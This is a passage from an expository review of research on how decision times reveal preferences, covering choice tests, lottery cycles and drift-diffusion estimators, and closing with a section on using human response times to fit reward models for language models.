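The published percentile seems more practical to us when one option is very popular. At *p* = 0.95, it is the 53rd percentile, close to the median, while the working paper's version is the 5th percentile and depends on a few unusually quick choices.

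Theorem 3 assumes that the noise has the same symmetric distribution in every pair, which economists call Fechnerian noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for both fruits, and the apple and the banana are better than the cracker by 0.84 and 0.25. The person again chooses them over the cracker 80% and 60% of the time. To predict how often the person would choose the apple over the banana, we

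1. find the time by which the person has chosen the banana over the cracker on half of all occasions, which is 4 seconds;
2. count how often the person has chosen the apple over the cracker by that time, which is 72% of all occasions.

The method predicts that the person would choose the apple over the banana 72% of the time. It works because a choice takes 4 seconds when the utility difference equals the banana's average advantage over the cracker. The person chooses the apple over the cracker faster than that when the apple's advantage is larger. Since the noise is the same in every pair, this happens exactly as often as the person would choose the apple over the banana.

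We could also predict 73% from the choice probabilities alone by assuming a logit model, but that model specifies the exact distribution of the noise. Theorem 3 requires only that the distribution be symmetric and the same for all pairs.

### What times can detect in general

Benkert, Liu and Netzer derive these results from a more general theorem in *Time is Knowledge* (2024, revised February 2026). They consider any hidden variable whose sign determines which of two responses a person gives. The further the variable is from zero, the faster the response. The variable could be a utility difference, a consumer's willingness to pay minus the price, or a survey respondent's happiness.

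The method is to choose any chronometric function that seems possible and use it to convert each decision time into a value of the hidden variable. The resulting trial distribution is probably wrong, because the function was a guess, but the true distribution must be a stretched or compressed version of it. If the trial distribution has some property, and would keep it under every stretching or compression that turns the guessed function into another possible one, then the true distribution has that property too.

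What we can learn therefore depends on how much we know about the chronometric function:

| Property to detect | What we need to know about the chronometric function |
|---|---|
| The average utility difference is positive | Its exact shape, apart from the unit of utility |
| Differences beyond any given size more often favour *x* than *y* | That it is the same for both options |
| The median difference is larger in one pair than in another | That it is the same in both pairs |
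| The average difference is larger in one pair than in another | Its exact shape, apart from the unit, and that it is the same in both pairs |

Theorem 1 replaces the first property in the table with the second, which guarantees a positive average and is much easier to detect. Theorem 2 similarly replaces averages with medians, since the two are equal when noise is symmetric. The original paper assumed that the chronometric function is the same for both options in a pair, but Benkert and colleagues also found that the published version of Theorem 2 does not need this assumption.

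Theorem 1 needs decision time to depend on the difference in the same way for both options. Suppose again that *x* is better by 1 on 60% of occasions and *y* is better by 2 on the rest. If decision time is 1 divided by the difference for both options, choices of *x* take 1 second and choices of *y* take 0.5 seconds. The quick choices of *y* make the test inconclusive, as they should. But if *x* is the default and choosing it takes only 0.4 seconds, then at every moment from 0.4 seconds on, *x* has been chosen more often than *y*, and the test wrongly shows that *x* is better on average.

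If the two options can have completely different chronometric functions, we can learn no more about which option is better from the times for a single pair than from the choice probabilities, because we can stretch the differences in favour of *x* without changing those in favour of *y*. With symmetric noise, we could still infer the better option from the choice probabilities and use Theorem 2 to compare two options through a third.

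Theorem 2 has its own weakness, because the chronometric function may differ between pairs. Someone might take longer to choose between the banana and the cracker simply because the two are harder to compare. Benkert and colleagues therefore require a larger gap between the two percentiles. If one pair could take up to 30% longer than the other at the same utility difference, we can infer a preference only when the percentiles differ by more than 30%.

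Measured response times also contain noise unrelated to utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from a symmetric model still pass their test when every time is multiplied by an independent random factor, as long as the noise in utility can produce differences of any size. The random factor turns the lead of *x* at each moment into an average of its leads at other moments, so the lead stays positive if it was positive throughout. But averaging can also hide an early lead of *y*. With noisy times, failing the test is therefore still evidence against *x* being better in the sense the test requires, but passing it is no longer proof that *x* is better. Non-decision time does not affect the test if it is constant and equal for both options, because it delays all choices by the same amount.

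The method can also use one choice from each of many people. Passing the test then means that *x* gives the group higher average utility, provided that response speed is unrelated to which option people prefer. If half of a group always flies and half always takes the bus, the fliers may be quicker because they care more, or because they are younger. To adjust for differences in people's general speed, Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each person's time by the time they took to answer a simple baseline question.

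Benkert and colleagues apply the general theorem to defaults in an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, in which about 600 people said whether they intended to get vaccinated against COVID-19. When the default was no appointment, 34.2% declined the vaccine, compared with 30.3% when the default was to keep an existing appointment. To estimate the share who would decline without a default, Benkert and colleagues assume that an indifferent person follows either default equally fast. They then look for the time at which the share who have declined under one default equals the share who have not yet accepted under the other.

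This gave an estimate of 33.8%, compared with the 33.5% who declined in a group that saw no default. Averaging the shares from the two default groups gave 32.3%, which was further off. But with roughly 200 people in each group, sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the close match is partly luck. When Benkert and colleagues repeatedly resampled the two default groups, their method came closest to the observed share in 55% of the samples, compared with 23% for the simple average and 22% for another published method.

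### Predicting choices between snacks and lotteries

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test of Theorem 1 to Clithero's experiment on choices between snacks, and Benkert and colleagues report that slightly more than 60% of the noisy choices revealed a preference. If people followed a symmetric model or a DDM with equally distant thresholds, all the noisy choices should have revealed one in a large enough sample. The rest may reflect asymmetric noise or biases, but chance could also explain many of them, since a single unusually quick choice of the less popular option is enough to give it an early lead.

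Theorem 2 can be checked more directly, by comparing its predictions with choices that were not used to make them. The snack experiment had 31 participants and 17 snacks. The researchers ranked the snacks for each person using only choices between each snack and a common reference snack, then predicted choices between the other pairs. About 80% of the predictions were correct, compared with about 74% for a logit model.

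Some of this success did not depend on decision times. If a person prefers snack A to the reference and the reference to snack B, transitivity already implies that they prefer A to B. Where transitivity gave no prediction, Benkert and colleagues found that about 65% of the predictions based on decision times were correct, which is better than guessing but well below the overall figure.

Accuracy in these harder cases rose towards 100% for the pairs with the largest gaps between percentiles. Benkert and colleagues take this as a sign that the chronometric function differs between pairs. We are less sure, because sampling error in the percentiles is less likely to reverse a large gap, so accuracy would rise with the gap even if the function were the same for every pair.

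Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested the same method on choices between lotteries, using data from two existing experiments. In one, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people faced 20 pairs of lotteries 12 times in each of four conditions that differed in display and time limit. In the other, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people in a brain scanner faced 10 pairs 20 times each. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani again used only the choices involving a reference lottery to predict the rest.

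| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions using decision times | 76% | 72% |
| Correct predictions from four standard models | 55–60% | 51–59% |

The improvements over the standard models are large, but they do not show how much the decision times contributed. The standard models each assume a particular form of utility and estimate one attitude to risk per person, so a ranking built lottery by lottery is more flexible. Transitivity again provides some of the predictions. A useful comparison would rank the lotteries by how often each is chosen over the reference lottery, ignoring the times.

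Predicting exact choice probabilities with Theorem 3 was less successful. The average error was 21 percentage points in the first lottery experiment and 26 in the second, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard model. In each experiment, the method was more accurate than some standard models and less accurate than others. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that the errors come from assuming identical noise in every pair. This is plausible, since the method did much better when it needed to assume only symmetry.

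### Are some preferences circular?

In the same two lottery experiments, some people usually chose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. Economists have long disagreed about whether such cycles reflect circular preferences or just noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use decision times to tell the two explanations apart.

Cycles can arise even if a person has a consistent ranking on every occasion. Suppose the ranking is *a*, *b*, *c* on a third of occasions, *b*, *c*, *a* on another third, and *c*, *a*, *b* on the rest. The person then chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, each two thirds of the time. If the first, second and third places in each ranking have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, then *a* is better than *b* by 1 on two thirds of occasions and worse by 2 on the remaining third. The average difference is zero,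 so the cycle does not reflect a preference. The test of Theorem 1 does not indicate a preference here, because the choices of *b* over *a* come from larger utility differences and are faster.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow for circular preferences by replacing the utility difference u(*x*) − u(*y*) with a strength of preference v(*x*, *y*), which need not come from separate utilities for *x* and *y*. In regret theory, for example, the value of taking a lottery depends on what the person would miss by not taking the other one. Theorem 1 still holds for each pair because its proof uses only the two options in that pair. If every pair in a cycle passes the test, and at least one passes strictly, no transitive preference can explain the data, whatever the distribution of the noise.

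As a first check, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues counted the cycles in which every choice was fast. If noise caused the cycles, most should include at least one slow choice, because noise most easily reverses a choice when the person is close to indifferent, and such choices tend to be slow. In Davis-Stober and colleagues' experiment, people on average chose in a circle in 21% of the possible cycles, and in 54% of those circular cases every choice was faster than the person's median. In Kalenscher and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 15% and 90%. The full test is more demanding, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that a substantial proportion of the cycles pass it too.

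In the most frequent cycles, a person repeatedly accepts a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but would not accept all of these small steps at once. The person then returns to the original lottery by accepting a much lower chance of winning a much larger prize. These cycles also limit how well any ranking can predict choices, including the rankings that Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani built from the same data.

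The result covers every distribution of noise, but it assumes that an equally strong preference produces an equally fast choice for both lotteries in a pair. If people are quicker to choose a lottery just because it has an eye-catching prize, a pair containing such a lottery could pass the test without reflecting a genuine preference. A cycle is genuine only if every pair in it reflects a genuine preference, so one such pair would be enough to create a false cycle.

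## What decision times add to choices in estimating preferences

The test of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can show which of two options a person prefers, but it does not estimate how strong the preference is. Estimating that requires stronger assumptions, and most researchers who combine choices with decision times assume a DDM with a constant threshold. In that model, decision times add the most information to the estimate when choices are nearly unanimous and almost none when choices are evenly split.

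### Choices that almost always go the same way

Suppose a person chooses an apple over a lemon 99% of the time, and an apple over a raw onion 99.9% of the time. The log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9, so the second utility difference is one and a half times the first. An experimenter who observes 100 choices from each pair will probably never see the onion chosen, and has a 37% chance of never seeing the lemon chosen. If neither is chosen, the two sets of choices are identical. Decision times distinguish the pairs much better. If the person takes an average of 1 second to choose between two equally liked options, the DDM predicts average times of 0.43 seconds for the lemon pair and 0.29 seconds for the onion pair. An average over 100 choices would usually be within about 0.05 seconds of these values.

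Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, compare how precisely we can estimate utility differences with and without decision times. With choices alone, precision depends on how much the choices vary, which they quickly stop doing as the preference gets stronger. When times are added, precision depends on the average decision time, which falls much more slowly. The table applies this to a single pair with a known threshold, showing how much information one choice gives about the utility difference, relative to a choice from a 50/50 pair.

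| Probability of the likelier option | Choice alone | Choice and time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 0.29 |

One timed choice from the 99% pair gives about as much information as eleven untimed ones. The last column also equals the average decision time relative to an even pair, so when times are recorded, a second of deliberation is equally informative for every pair. With choices alone, a second of deliberation on the 99% pair gives less than a tenth as much information as a second on an even pair.

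Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips all look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping probably liked the product more.

### Average choice divided by average time

The simplest estimator counts each choice of the apple as +1 and each choice of the other fruit as −1. Rearranging the DDM's formula for the average decision time then gives

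average signed choice / average decision time = drift / threshold.

In the earlier fruit example, the person chose the apple over the banana 75% of the time in 1 second. The average signed choice is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and dividing it by the decision time gives a ratio of 0.5/1 = 0.5. They chose the apple over the carrot 90% of the time in 0.8 seconds, so the average signed choice is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1. The utility difference between the apple and the carrot is therefore twice the difference between the apple and the banana.

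A logit model fitted to the choices alone gives the same answer here, because the log-odds are 1.10 and 2.20. But log-odds measure the drift times the threshold, so greater caution raises the logit estimate and lowers the ratio.

The estimators differ most when every choice is the same. Suppose this person chooses the apple over the lemon all 50 times, taking half a second on average. The log-odds are infinite, so the logit model has no finite estimate for this pair. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so the estimated difference is four times as large as the one between the apple and the banana.

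Experimenters rarely repeat each pair often enough to calculate a separate ratio for it. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan instead write utility as a formula with a few parameters, such as the value of a dollar and the cost of a day's delay. They choose the parameters that minimise the average, over all choices, of

(decision time × *g*²)/2 − signed choice × *g*,

where *g* is the ratio that the formula predicts for the pair. With only one pair, the best *g* is the average signed choice divided by the average time. With many pairs, each can appear just once, because the formula connects them. For the simple DDM, this is also the maximum likelihood estimate.

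The ratio remains correct if the starting point of the evidence varies randomly from one choice to the next, as long as it averages zero, but a lasting habit distorts it. The traveller who likes the car and the airplane equally, but drives 75% of the time out of habit and takes 1.5 seconds on average to decide, has a ratio of 0.33 in favour of the car instead of the correct value of zero.

Non-decision time distorts the ratio too. If we forget to subtract half a second of it in the fruit example, the ratios fall from 0.5, 1 and 2 to 0.33, 0.62 and 1. The strongest preference looks three times as strong as the weakest instead of four times. The preferences are still in the right order, which may be why Li and colleagues found in simulations that leaving non-decision time in had little effect on finding a person's favourite option.

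### Ranking people who all make the same choice

Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether decision times can rank real people as they rank Anne and Bob. In one experiment, all 61 participants were first asked whether they would accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone for whom a loss matters 1.6 times as much as an equal gain would be indifferent. Most of the 44 people who refused must be more loss-averse than that, but their refusals do not show which of them is the most loss-averse.

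People who refused faster tended to be more loss-averse over all 30 questions in the experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Among the 17 who accepted, faster people tended to be less loss-averse, with a correlation of 0.41, but in so small a group this could be due to chance.

Konovalov and Krajbich then used data on choices about risk, delay and sharing money. For each kind of preference, they took a few questions to which most people gave the same answer and kept only the people who gave that answer. They compared each person's median decision time on these questions with the preference estimated from all of that person's choices.

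| Preference | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 19 | 0.50 |
| Impatience | 25 | 0.59 |
| Dislike of having less than someone else | 26 | 0.50 |
| Dislike of having more than someone else | 20 | 0.84 |

Slower people tended to be closer to the point where they would have chosen differently. These correlations are impressive for 4 to 10 questions per person, but the groups are small. With 19 people, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The method also requires people to be about equally cautious and equally quick at reading and responding.

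They could even estimate preferences without looking at the choices. For each person, they took the slowest tenth of the decisions, calculated the parameter value at which the person would be indifferent in each, and averaged these values. The results correlated with the choice-based estimates at between 0.44 and 0.71. A DDM fitted to all the decision times, with the same threshold for everyone, did slightly worse (0.36 to 0.57). Focusing on slow decisions works because very slow ones occur almost only near indifference, whereas quick ones can occur at any strength of preference.

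Decision times also predicted which choices people would reverse when they faced the same question again. In the experiment on risk, people took a median of 2.36 seconds on choices they later reversed and 1.40 seconds on choices they repeated. In the experiment on money now or later, the times were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. The relation held after the researchers controlled for the estimated utility difference, so decision times contained information about individual choices that the fitted preferences did not.

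Konovalov and Krajbich judged the rankings against estimates from choices, so decision times could at best match those estimates. To show that times add information when we already have many choices, we need to predict choices that were not used to fit the model.

### Predicting choices between money now and money later

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan did this with real data that Amasino and colleagues had collected. One hundred people each made about 141 choices between $10 after a delay and a smaller amount immediately. For each person, the researchers fitted their models to the first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so.

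| Model | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| DDM, choices and times | 6.3% |
| DDM, choices only (logit) | 7.5% |
| Race model, choices and times | 12.2% |

Adding decision times to the DDM therefore prevented about one error in six, or half an error per person. The gain is modest, as we might expect after 100 choices per person. Times should help more when there are fewer choices, though this comparison does not test that. The poor result for the race model shows that using times can make estimates worse if the model relating them to preferences is wrong.

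Including times also changed the estimated preferences. For almost 90% of people, the discount factor was higher when the model used times, so the logit model made them look slightly less patient. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan consider the estimates with times more credible because that model predicts choices better. This is reasonable, but both models assume utility is linear in the amount and the delay, and an error in that assumption could affect them differently.

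We are less convinced by their evidence that the model predicts times accurately. About 95% of the observed times were within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the DDM were exactly right, only about 80% should be that close, so the observed times varied less than the model predicted. This may be partly because measured times include a fairly constant non-decision time.

### Learning reward functions from comparisons

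Developers of AI language models face a similar estimation problem. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward function, which gives every response a score. The standard way to fit this function is a logit model of the choices, which this field calls the Bradley–Terry model. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

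Li and colleagues began with a simpler task, in which an algorithm has a limited amount of a person's time to identify their favourite option. The algorithm chooses which pairs to show and drops options that look poor. This is a version of the bandit problem, in which a learner must find the best of several options by trying them. The researchers fitted a DDM to each participant in three real data sets, then used the fitted models to simulate the choices and decision times from which the algorithm learned.

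In all three data sets, the algorithm made fewer mistakes with decision times than without them. Concentrating on close pairs without using times did worse still, even though choices between close pairs are more informative, because those choices take longer and the algorithm does not know in advance which pairs are close. However, the simulated people had constant thresholds and non-decision times, so these results only show how much decision times can add if the DDM is correct.

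Reward functions for language models raise a further difficulty. Each pair may appear only once, so there is no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, first predict the average time *t̂* for each pair from its content and make a rough estimate *r̂* of the reward difference, for example with a logit fit. They then choose the final reward difference *r* to minimise the average of

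(signed choice − (observed time − *t̂*) × *r̂* − *r* × *t̂*)².

The middle term corrects for errors in the predicted time. Without it, a predicted time that is 10% too high makes the estimated reward difference 9% too low. The correction reduces this error to about 1%, even if the rough estimate of the reward is also 10% too high. The two errors multiply, so the result is accurate as long as both are fairly small.

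Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear reward functions, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but only polynomially when decision times are added. They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 computer-generated images with their prompts, and the estimated rewards were clearly more accurate with decision times. The prompts and images were real, but an existing scoring model served as the true reward function, and a DDM generated every choice and time. The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function and the same threshold.

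*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the much weaker assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences only within a group of similar comparisons. A group might contain one person's comparisons, so that slow readers are never compared with fast ones. As with Echenique and Saito's axioms, the exact form of the relation between speed and strength of preference doesn't matter.

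The method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of zero at the end. It then fits rewards that make these rankings likely, using Luce's rule to pick first place, then second place from the rest, and so on. Suppose a group has two comparisons, the faster with a reward difference of 2 and the slower with a difference of 1. The observed ranking then has a probability of 49%. If the differences were swapped, it would be 22%. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to the logit model.

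With simulated choices and times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the accuracy of the logit model using only 61–83% of the data. Real times from MultiPref, in which 227 people compared responses from language models, did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this was because people also had to rate the strength of their preferences and explain them, which added time unrelated to preference.

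The same method did work when they ranked comparisons by how much the four people who judged each pair agreed, raising accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points over the logit model. Agreement among four people is a rough estimate of a choice probability in the group, so here choice probabilities were a better guide to strength of preference than times were. We give this result more weight than the simulations because it comes from real people doing the job for which developers would want to use the times.

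### Averaging over people who disagree

A single reward function cannot describe people who want different things. One solution is to infer each new person's rewards from a few of their choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple transformer, the kind of network behind language models, makes systematic errors for some people when given only their choices, however many there are. Adding decision times removes these errors in theory. Their conclusion that such adaptation is impossible from choices alone seems too strong. The errors arise because their network applies a fixed linear rule to a nonlinear relation, and an ordinary logit fit would recover a person's rewards, apart from their scale, from enough varied choices.

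That solution can't be used when people are anonymous and each makes only one choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average utility difference in such a group. The earlier example of skewed noise also applies to a group in which 60% of travellers prefer the airplane to the bus by 1 and 40% prefer the bus by 2. The bus is better by 0.2 on average, but 54% of the choices are for the airplane if the threshold and the noise both equal 1, which makes an even choice take 1 second on average.

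Dividing the average signed choice by the average time does not solve the problem. It gives 0.11 in favour of the airplane, because this ratio weights people by how long they take, and those who prefer the airplane care less and decide more slowly. Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each signed choice by a weight that depends on its own time, and then take the average:

| Decision time | Weight |
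|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 9 |
| 0.25 s | 3 |
| 0.5 s | 1 |
| 1 s | 0.16 |
| 2 s | 0.004 |

They prove that these weights give the correct average for any distribution of preferences, provided everyone follows a DDM with the same threshold. They estimate that threshold from the fastest times, because a very quick choice requires an unusually large push from noise toward one option, and how rare such a push is depends mainly on the threshold.

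The weights make the method sensitive to small errors in short times. If a choice takes 0.25 seconds but the measurement includes another 0.25 seconds of non-decision time, its weight falls from 3 to 1. Someone who presses a key by accident after 0.1 seconds counts as much as nine people who decide in 0.5 seconds. Echenique and colleagues propose adjustments for non-decision time and unequal thresholds, but differences in people's caution are hard to adjust for when each person is anonymous and chooses only once.

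In simulations, the error of their estimate kept falling as the sample grew, while the logit model's error levelled off. They also tried to recover the average weights that 98 people gave to money and delay, using 13,793 real choices that Amasino and colleagues had collected and treating the choices as anonymous. With 5,000 choices, the direction of the weights estimated using decision times was about 3.6 degrees from the target, while the logit model levelled off at about 6.5 degrees. Both estimates are close, and the target was an average of logit fits to each person's choices, so it gave more influence to people with higher thresholds.

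Echenique and colleagues want to use the average to judge what is best for the group, which requires comparing strength of preference between people. Decision times alone cannot justify this comparison, because the DDM measures each person's utility relative to the noise in their own evidence. A person who is clearer about their tastes will therefore decide faster and count for more in the average. Even among equally cautious people, we would have to assume that equal speed means equally strong preferences.
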